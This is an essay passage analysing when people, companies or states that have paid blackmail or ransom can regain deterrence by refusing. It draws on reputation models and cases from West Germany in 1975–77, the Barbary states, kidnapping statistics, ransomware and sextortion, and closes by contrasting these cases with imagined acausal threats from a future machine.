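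Some threateners look only at how often a person has given in. In a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, also in the survey, observers wrongly assume that an ordinary player behaves well at some constant rate, and they attend only to how often the player has behaved well or badly. Later good behavior makes an old lapse count for less, but the lapse stays in the record. Suppose a threatener's forecast is the share of past demands a woman has paid, and he leaves her alone if it is below 0.4. If she had paid once, two refusals would be enough. If she had paid ten times, she would need 16.

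### What a threatener can infer from silence and from a refusal

The standard example shows how much someone who has paid can benefit from a possible change of type. Suppose that payers always pay, refusers never do, and everybody knows she has just paid. In each period, a payer has a 0.2 chance of becoming a refuser. Threateners can't see this change, and refusers never turn back. While nobody threatens her, the chance that she would still pay shrinks by a fifth each period.

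| Quiet periods since the payment | Chance that she would pay | Expected gain from a serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +9.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | +3.6 |
| 3 | 0.51 | +1.7 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −1.1 |

The forecast chance that she will pay falls below 0.4, the break-even rate for serious threateners, only after five quiet periods. Bluffers, who break even at 0.1, remain interested for ten. Both figures assume that a payer has a 0.2 chance per period of becoming a refuser. If that chance is 0.05, she has to wait 18 periods before serious threateners lose interest. If it is 0.2 but refusers can also turn back into payers, with a chance above about 0.13 per period, the forecast never falls below 0.4.

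She needs five quiet periods, but threatening her is profitable in each of them, so somebody will probably do it before they are over. If she pays, the count starts again from the top of the table.

If she refuses, the threateners learn much more than they would from silence. To be realistic, suppose that payers refuse 30% of the time, perhaps because they are short of cash or think the threat is a bluff. The next threatener puts the chance that she is a payer at 0.8, which is where it stands one period after a payment. He forecasts payment with a chance of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, so he threatens her. She refuses. A payer would have done that three times in ten and a refuser always, so the chance that she is a payer is now

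(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55.

The forecast for the next threat is 0.55 × 0.7, or about 0.38. One refusal has put her just below the break-even rate for serious threats. Two more refusals in a row would lower the forecast to about 0.07, where bluffers also lose interest.

Her refusal lowers his forecast only because he allowed a 0.2 chance that she had changed since she paid. Had he put the chance that she was a payer at 1, as Kreps and Wilson's rivals do after a concession, he would have counted her refusal among the 30% of threats that a payer refuses and gone on forecasting payment at 0.7. One refusal is also barely enough. If he starts at 0.9 instead of 0.8, it leaves his forecast at 0.51, and she has to refuse again.

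### The price of the first refusal

A woman who has paid before will probably have to refuse at least once while the threatener is serious, and lose 50 by doing so, whereas a woman who has never paid may deter threats without having to refuse one.

Suppose that if she keeps paying she will lose 10 in this period and in every later one, and that a single refusal ends the threats for good. Let *d* be her discount factor, the weight she gives to a loss in the next period compared with the same loss now. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next period at all. Paying for ever costs her 10/(1 − *d*), so refusing is better if

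50 < 10/(1 − *d*),

which means *d* > 0.8.

Kreps and Wilson's model gives the same limit. A weak chain gives in to the first rival if its discount factor is below 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is what it gains by keeping a rival out, divided by what it loses by fighting instead of sharing the market. The target gains 10 when nobody threatens her, and refusing leaves her 40 worse off than paying, so *a* is 0.25 and the limit is 0.8. This condition applies to a chain that has never given in, so below 0.8 nobody who is only protecting a reputation would refuse a serious threat, whether or not they had paid before.

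The earlier payment affects how many refusals she needs. If it takes *k* refusals in a row to persuade the threateners, and she loses 50 with each one, the condition becomes *d*^*k* > 0.8. For two refusals, *d* has to be above 0.89, and for three, above 0.93. The threshold is lower if there is only an even chance that the threatener will follow through. She then loses 25 on average by refusing, and a single refusal is worthwhile once *d* is above 0.6.

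How often the threats come matters as much as patience. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year should refuse if she can expect a demand every year, since her discount factor of 0.95 is well above the 0.8 threshold. If she expects a demand every five years, the discount factor from one to the next is only 0.77, and she should pay. Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion about firms' reputations, which are worth more, and justify larger sacrifices, the more often firms can use them. A shipping line that passes the same coast every week has far more reason to accept the losses from a first refusal than a family that will probably never meet another kidnapper.

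This analysis assumes the threatener has no reputation of his own. Kreps and Wilson also study a single rival who keeps coming back and who may himself be strong, meaning that he would rather fight than stay away. Each side, if weak, then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give way first, and both lose heavily in the meantime. With the standard numbers in their continuous-time formula, the two sides are evenly matched when the chance that the threatener is strong equals the sixth power of the chance that the target is. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is committed, they are evenly matched when the chance that he is strong is only one in 64. If that chance is higher, a weak target will sometimes give in immediately. She is at this disadvantage because each round of refusal costs her an extra 40 to save 10, while he risks 6 to gain 9. A late refuser facing a gang with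 a reputation to protect should therefore expect a longer and more expensive contest than the condition *d* > 0.8 implies.

### Making a change of policy believable

Since the first refusal does her so much harm, it would help her to persuade threateners beforehand that she will refuse. Announcing a new policy won't do much by itself, because someone who would still pay gains just as much from saying "I no longer pay" as someone who would refuse.

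A threatener has more evidence of a change if he can see a reason for it. In the calculations above, threateners allowed a 0.2 chance per period for a change they couldn't observe. Suppose a company pays a ransom and then installs good backups, and gangs now think there is a 50% chance that it has become a committed refuser. If payers pay 70% of the time, the gangs' estimate of the chance of payment drops from 0.7 to 0.35 before the company has refused anyone. The backups can have this effect even if they don't make refusal cheaper than payment. Kreps and Wilson observe that a firm preparing for a rival only has to make fighting possible, and perhaps lead rivals to think it more likely that fighting would suit the firm, even if fighting isn't its best response.

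New management is a weaker reason to expect refusal than it seems. In most models where a player's type can change, nobody sees the change, but *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who replace a politician themselves and so know that they have a new one. They regard the newcomer as a random draw from the pool of politicians. Gangs that see a new board take over may likewise disregard the old payment, but they will then judge the company as they would any other. If three-quarters of companies are payers, they will put the chance of payment at about 0.53 and threaten the new board too, so it still has to earn a reputation for refusing.

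A public rule gives a payer more to lose by paying again, as in Pruss's model of commitment. It also makes each breach obvious, which helps because, as Kreps and Wilson argue, people trust a reputation more when a single lapse would destroy it. If the rule has an exception for emergencies, the payer can call every demand an emergency, so threateners learn less from seeing her keep to the rule.

An organisation's reputation can survive leaks of its private doubts. In *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, Wiseman (2009) models a chain store whose rivals receive a stream of outside hints that would eventually reveal its true type completely. As long as the hints are noisy enough, a patient weak chain still does strictly better than the worst outcome its rivals could force on it.

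The most convincing evidence that a target now refuses threats is a refusal that visibly hurt her. If a bluffer makes a demand, gets nothing and goes away, observers learn little, since payers also refuse when they suspect a bluff. They learn more if the threatener was plainly serious and the target let the harm happen, because few payers would have done the same. A payer who expects many more threats might, since she has good reason to accept the harm in order to look like a refuser, which is how a weak chain store keeps its rivals away. Whether she is only acting like a refuser doesn't matter to the next threatener, so long as he expects her to refuse him too. He has more reason to doubt that she will if she has few threats left to face. A director who retires next month has little use for a reputation, so his past refusals will not protect him for long, whereas a state or a large company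 has no obvious point at which the threats will end.

None of these methods applies to a private acausal case. No threatener saw the frightened donor pay, so she has no reputation with threateners to repair. If a future machine judged her by an old model of her mind, as in retro blackmail, neither years of silence nor a public refusal that harmed her would change that model.

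## What happened when people and states that had paid began to refuse

States that have given in to threats sometimes start refusing them. The first refusals often led to deaths. It is hard to tell how many later threats these refusals prevented, because the governments that refused were usually also hunting down the people who made the threats. West Germany is the clearest case because it gave in to one group of militants and refused another within two months.

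### West Germany, 1975 to 1977

On 27 February 1975, the militant 2 June Movement kidnapped Peter Lorenz, a candidate for mayor of West Berlin, and demanded the release of imprisoned comrades. The authorities flew five prisoners to South Yemen with 120,000 marks, and the kidnappers released Lorenz unharmed on the night of 4 March. The historian Matthias Dahlke reconstructed the decision from government files in *Nur eingeschränkte Krisenbereitschaft*. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt leaned towards refusing, but he was ill and abstained at the decisive moment, and he would not have had a majority anyway. In a poll taken during the crisis, 56% of respondents favoured giving in and 31% opposed it.

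Interior ministry officials argued for the exchange on pragmatic grounds. They expected more attacks and thought the state would eventually have to give in to one, so letting Lorenz die would be pointless. This reasoning would have been sound if their forecast had been right, because a refusal that harms the target is worth making for the sake of reputation only if the target will also refuse next time.

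Afterwards the government did not announce that it would never give in again. In answers drafted for the press, officials said that such a declaration would not have prevented the kidnapping, and that the government might have to weaken it in a real case. They also argued about whether to keep their side of the bargain. Most of the federal states wanted to ask South Yemen to extradite the freed prisoners, but West Berlin's mayor, Klaus Schütz, wanted to honour the promise, probably because he feared reprisals. The government settled on a worldwide search that left out Yemen.

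On 24 April, members of the Red Army Faction (RAF), a more violent group, seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded freedom for 26 prisoners, including the RAF's leaders. This time Schmidt refused. He told parliament the next day, in his *Regierungserklärung 25.4.75* (1975), that ten of the twelve hostages were free. The attackers had killed the other two, one of them before the government received the demands.

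The greater demand at Stockholm may partly explain the refusal. The prisoners on the list included people whom Schmidt held responsible for at least nine deaths and more than 100 injuries, and he told parliament that releasing them would have strained the country's security beyond imagining. Even a government with no policy might have exchanged five lesser prisoners for Lorenz and refused to exchange these 26. But the size of the demand does not explain the whole change. Helmut Kohl, the opposition leader who had pressed hard for the exchange in March, supported the refusal in April, and Dahlke found that the Lorenz case was the last in which the West German state gave in to terrorists.

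The RAF tried again two and a half years later. On 5 September 1977 it kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, after killing his driver and three police officers, and demanded the release of eleven prisoners. In October, Palestinian allies of the group hijacked a Lufthansa airliner, the *Landshut*, to add to the pressure. The government refused to release anyone. On 18 October a police commando unit stormed the aircraft in Mogadishu, killing three hijackers. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, the rescue left all the hostages unhurt, but the hijackers had already shot the captain. Three of the RAF's leaders then killed themselves in prison, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer.

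The West German government offered money to others even as it refused the hijackers. According to Time's *Terror and Triumph at Mogadishu*, the government told its envoy, who was following the hijacked plane, to offer South Yemen development funds for permission to land. South Yemen turned him down. Such an offer is consistent with a policy of refusing threats, but a militant might not distinguish it from giving in to the hijackers.

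Schleyer's family had meanwhile asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the exchange, and the court refused two days before the rescue. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) accepted that the state has a duty to protect every life, but left the government free to decide how. One of the court's reasons was that if constitutional law fixed the response in advance, terrorists could predict what the state would do, and the state could not protect its citizens. The court's wording applies to any fixed rule. It is a sound objection to a rule that the state must always give in, but a much weaker one to a rule that it must never give in, since refusal deters a threatener only if he expects it. An unpredictable government remains free to save a particular hostage, but a kidnapper who thinks it has an even chance of giving in may find those odds good enough.

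The Stockholm refusal did not persuade the RAF that threats were useless, though in 1977 the group demanded the release of fewer prisoners and took a hostage it thought the state would find harder to abandon. Brian Michael Jenkins writes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, that German terrorists carried out no further kidnappings after that autumn. He connects this with the deaths of the RAF's leaders, after which the number of German terrorists fell. Since the leaders died on the same night as the state's most visible refusal, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

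Whatever it taught the militants about the state, giving in also freed prisoners who could attack again. Gabriele Kröcher-Tiedemann, one of the five prisoners exchanged for Lorenz, took part in the attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna that December, and in 1977 she shot two policemen in Switzerland. Schmidt later called the exchange a grave mistake.

### England and the Danes

England under King Æthelred II is the standard example of paying repeatedly. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of annals, records payments to Danish fleets of 10,000 pounds in 991, 16,000 in 994, 24,000 in 1002, 36,000 in 1007 and 48,000 in 1012. Historians disagree on whether to trust the larger figures. The Danish king Swein conquered the country anyway in 1013, and his son Cnut collected still more after taking the throne.

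At least one of the payments worked. Olaf Tryggvason, one of the leaders paid in 994, promised never to return to England as an enemy and kept his word. But other leaders came instead. Æthelred could buy off one fleet at a time, but everyone else with ships could see from each payment how much silver England could raise.

Refusing to pay the Danes might not have served Æthelred better. A raider who received no silver could still burn a town and profit by carrying off its goods. The argument for refusing threats applies only when the threatener's sole reason to do the harm is to influence the target, which was at most partly true of the Danes. Without an army or fleet able to stop them, a king who refused to pay would have lost the plunder instead of the tribute. Æthelred assembled a large fleet in 1009, but it broke up in a quarrel among its commanders before it fought anyone.

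### The United States and the Barbary states

The United States took twenty years to move from paying the rulers of the Barbary states in North Africa to refusing them. Corsairs from Algiers captured American merchant ships and held the crews for ransom. In 1795 the American government agreed to pay about $640,000 and to send naval supplies every year. According to a Harvard Kennedy School student journal, Washington, Adams and Jefferson all authorised payments to the Barbary states.

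Tripoli's ruler had settled for less than Algiers received, and soon wanted more. G. Thomas Woodward, quoted in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, summed up dealing with these states: "no payment was ever final." Jefferson refused the new demand in 1801, and Tripoli declared war. In 1803 it captured the frigate *Philadelphia* and about 300 men. Under the 1805 peace treaty, the Americans paid $60,000 for the prisoners but no tribute.

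Meanwhile, the United States kept sending tribute to Algiers until 1815, when a naval squadron under Stephen Decatur forced Algiers to accept a new treaty. For most of the period, the country was refusing Tripoli while paying Algiers, and even its refusal of Tripoli ended with a ransom. It would be fairer to see that ransom as one more payment to get 300 men home than as a relapse, because the Americans had given up the payments most likely to bring further demands.

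The United States had almost no navy in 1795, but by 1815 it had one that had just fought the British. Its new policy of refusal was believable because the rulers of Algiers could see the ships, just as a company's refusal to pay a second ransom is believable if it has visibly installed backups since the first. The case is therefore weak evidence that refusal works on its own, since the United States could have done little to protect its sailors if it had refused in 1795.

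### Counting kidnappings

The best statistical case against making concessions is *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). It tests whether kidnappers took more hostages from a group of countries after winning concessions over its citizens. It compares three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say publicly that they don't pay; the European Union without the United Kingdom; and ten countries that reportedly do pay, most of them also in the Union, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The study uses a Poisson change-point model, which treats kidnappings as rare events that happen at some average rate and estimates when that rate changed.

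Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was between 26% and 57%. They also found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

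In these figures, the American row comes closest to showing a late refusal. Kidnappers of Americans won something in nearly a quarter of cases before 2001 and in about a tenth afterwards. The study concludes that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% rise in the median rate of kidnappings by holding to their policy. But that conclusion depends on a comparison with a hypothetical in which they made concessions, so nobody observed the kidnappings that refusal is supposed to have prevented.

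Jenkins looked for a visible effect of the American policy of refusing demands and could not find one. The policy dates from March 1973, when Palestinian militants in Khartoum seized two American diplomats and made demands that included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the militants killed the diplomats and a Belgian official. A database of terrorist incidents records 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. That is about eight a year, too few to support firm conclusions, and the variation has more to do with where kidnapping was common than with any change in American policy.

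*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the think tank New America, reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of cases. It covered 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Americans were the largest group, at 225, ahead of 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Policy made much more difference to whether hostages were freed. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans.

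### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues examine whether kidnappings within a group of countries rose after concessions, while New America compares totals between countries. Those totals can mislead, because they depend on how many people from each country were within reach of kidnappers. Suppose that four times as many Americans as French people had been living and travelling in dangerous places. With 225 American hostages and 143 French ones, a French person there would have faced about two and a half times an American's risk. If the French had outnumbered the Americans, the Americans would have faced the higher risk. No one has good figures for how many people from each country were in these places, and the French are especially numerous in North Africa, where al-Qaeda's affiliates took many hostages for ransom.

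For a government's policy to protect its own citizens in particular, kidnappers also have to know their victims' nationality before taking them. Jenkins thinks that most take whoever is available, and he cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point that reached the same conclusion. In some countries, criminal gangs seize foreigners and then sell them to political groups. Even if kidnappers don't check nationality, payments by any government might make foreigners as a whole more attractive targets.

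Secret payments also make it hard to judge whether refusing worked. In 1971 Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador and released him after eight months, although the Uruguayan government had freed no one. Many people took this as a victory for refusing. Three decades later a British newspaper reported that the guerrillas had received £42,000 in a deal arranged through Chile's president. Researchers will credit the release to refusal or to concession depending on how they code the case.

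It is also unclear whose concession should count. The American government doesn't pay ransoms to terrorists, but it has generally let families and companies do so, and other governments have released prisoners to free Americans. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing Americans held in Lebanon. As some came home, militants there kidnapped others and so kept a supply of hostages to trade. A kidnapper who knows this history could reasonably expect to get something for an American, whatever the official policy.

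Even if concessions and later kidnappings are correlated, kidnappers may not have been learning who pays. A busy group takes more hostages and has more chances to win concessions, so both can rise together. Ransoms also pay for weapons, vehicles and men, so a group that has just received several million dollars can carry out more kidnappings even if its opinion of the payer hasn't changed. Refusing to pay helps straight away if the problem is the money, but if the problem is the payer's reputation, it helps only once kidnappers believe the payments have stopped.

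Jenkins thinks there is more support for the claim that concessions encourage kidnapping than for the claim that refusing deters it. In Brazil, guerrillas who won the release of 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969 went on to win 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused and still had kidnappings, many of them for publicity. Someone who stops paying may therefore remove the extra incentive that paying created, but not the original motive, such as publicity.

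### What refusing can cost the hostages

After years of paying ransoms, France resolved in 2010 to pay fewer and attempt more rescues. President Sarkozy made this change after a failed raid to free the aid worker Michel Germaneau, whom Al-Qaeda's North African branch murdered in response. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostages who died between 2001 and 2016 died after that raid, and it attributes the increase to the new approach. Its own details suggest a more complicated cause, because five of the dead, including Germaneau, died during rescue attempts or in reprisals for real or threatened raids. These deaths show the danger of rescues at least as much as the danger of not paying. France also did not keep to the new approach, and it paid the Islamic State in 2014.

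Refusing concessions can deter kidnappings and still leave more hostages dead or in captivity. By the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, a country that would have 100 kidnappings if it refused concessions would have 187 if it made them. If policy also explains the whole difference between American and European release rates, 75 of the 100 hostages would never come home under refusal, compared with about 36 of the 187 under concessions.

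This calculation understates the case for refusing in some ways. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, the 87 extra hostages all suffer captivity, and the ransoms pay for violence against people who never appear in the hostage figures. But an 87% rise in kidnappings does not by itself settle whether refusing is better. At these release rates, refusing would have to prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings to leave fewer hostages unfreed.

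### Catching the threatener

In Jenkins's view, the most powerful way to reduce kidnapping has been to catch the kidnappers and break up their groups. Brazil's guerrillas won every negotiation, but the military government still destroyed them through mass arrests and torture. Uruguay and Argentina also crushed their guerrillas brutally. In the United States, the police achieved a similar result within the law. Kidnapping for ransom was fairly common there in the 1920s and 1930s, until the death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son led to tougher federal laws. The government didn't stop families from paying, but the FBI used the negotiations to find the kidnappers. It caught nearly all of them, and the crime became rare.

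The standard example shows why this works even when every victim pays. Suppose the threatener is certain to collect his 10, but afterwards faces a chance *c* of being caught, which he counts as a loss of 50. Including the cost of 1 for making the threat, it pays him only if

10 > 1 + 50*c*,

which means *c* < 0.18. If the police catch more than about one in five, threats stop being worthwhile against even the most reliable payer. Someone who has already paid can still contribute to this by telling the police everything she knows, and doing so doesn't require her to face the threatened harm.

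Where the police are weak, one party's refusal can shift the threats to others. When Argentina's government refused to deal with urban guerrillas in the early 1970s, the guerrillas began making demands on companies, first for food for poor neighbourhoods and then for cash. The sums rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Embassy takeovers declined as governments became less willing to meet demands, but HSToday, a homeland security news site, points out that embassies were also heavily fortified by then.

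### Ransomware and payment bans

Companies now face a similar choice with ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A company that pays may therefore be buying both a key to unlock its files and a promise to delete the copies. The gang can't take back a working key once it has supplied one, but the company has no way to check that the copies have been deleted.

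Several well-known victims found that paying did not end the threat. Change Healthcare, an American medical billing company, paid about $22 million in 2024, and a second group then demanded money for what it said was the same data. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024, but the following May somebody used the stolen data to threaten individual school districts. When British police and their partners took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. These cases show that a gang's promise to delete data is unreliable. They don't show how often a second demand follows, because a company that pays and hears nothing more has no reason to announce it.

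Governments have started to regulate ransomware payments. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a payment within 72 hours. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying, and would require other companies to tell it before they paid. Reporting rules should make it easier to measure repeat demands and find the gangs, though they don't stop anyone from paying.

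A ban goes further, because it makes paying worse for the victim, as Pruss's self-imposed penalty does, and also covers victims who would never have imposed such a penalty on themselves. Italy, which had 487 ransom kidnappings by criminal gangs between 1970 and 1982, outlawed ransom payments and froze some families' bank accounts. Colombia also banned payments for a time. Jenkins found little apparent effect on kidnapping in either country, and he warns that such laws drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals.

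A ban on ransomware payments by public bodies has a better chance of working than a ban on families paying kidnappers, because a hospital's managers aren't deciding about their own child and auditors can see where a public body's money goes. But if the ban covers only some victims, gangs may turn to the others, as the Argentine guerrillas did. The ban also won't help a hospital whose systems are down in the months before gangs accept that it can't pay.

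### Sextortion

Sextortion is a threat to publish someone's intimate images unless they send money or more images. It is probably the form of blackmail that most often leaves private people wondering whether to stop paying. Police, including the FBI, advise victims to stop dealing with the blackmailer, keep the messages as evidence and report the crime, whether or not they have already paid.

That advice is sound, though it rests on little direct evidence about people who comply and then refuse. Surveys of victims tend to miss those whom the blackmailer left alone after one payment, since they have less reason to seek help or answer questions. The surveys may also miss people who refused and suffered no harm. Continued payment looks bad because the blackmailer keeps the images however much the victim pays, so he can always ask again. A victim who complies by sending more images also gives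 him more to threaten her with.

Refusing may still lead to exposure. A kidnapper who kills a hostage loses what he was bargaining with and risks a murder charge, but a blackmailer abroad can send a picture to a list of contacts in a few seconds. If carrying out the threat loses him 0.1 instead of 5 in the standard example, a threat he means to carry out is worth making whenever the chance of yielding is above about 11%, barely above the 10% for a bluff. A victim is therefore relying on his having other people to threaten who might still pay, and on the police and the websites where he would post the images, because he loses too little by punishing her for that to protect her.

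### Threats that leave no record

These cases can't test the argument about predictors. Most of the kidnappers took whoever was within reach, and the rest judged their targets by wealth, nationality or past payments. As far as anyone knows, none of them tried to predict whether a target would later read an argument and change its mind. To test whether a foreseen refusal prevents threats, a researcher would need to know what the threatener predicted before acting, and compare targets who were going to refuse with similar targets who weren't. The databases list only actual threats, so they leave out cases where a gang considers a company, foresees that it won't pay and moves on.

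These cases are even less like an acausal threat. The RAF sent demands and watched the government's response, and within weeks everyone knew whether the prisoners would go free. A frightened donor who has been giving money to appease an imagined machine and stops has nobody to tell, and nothing that happens in her lifetime will show her whether the machine would have punished her. Schleyer's murder is some evidence about the risk of refusing kidnappers who already hold a hostage, but neither it nor the safe return of the hostages from Mogadishu is evidence about whether a machine would harm her for stopping.
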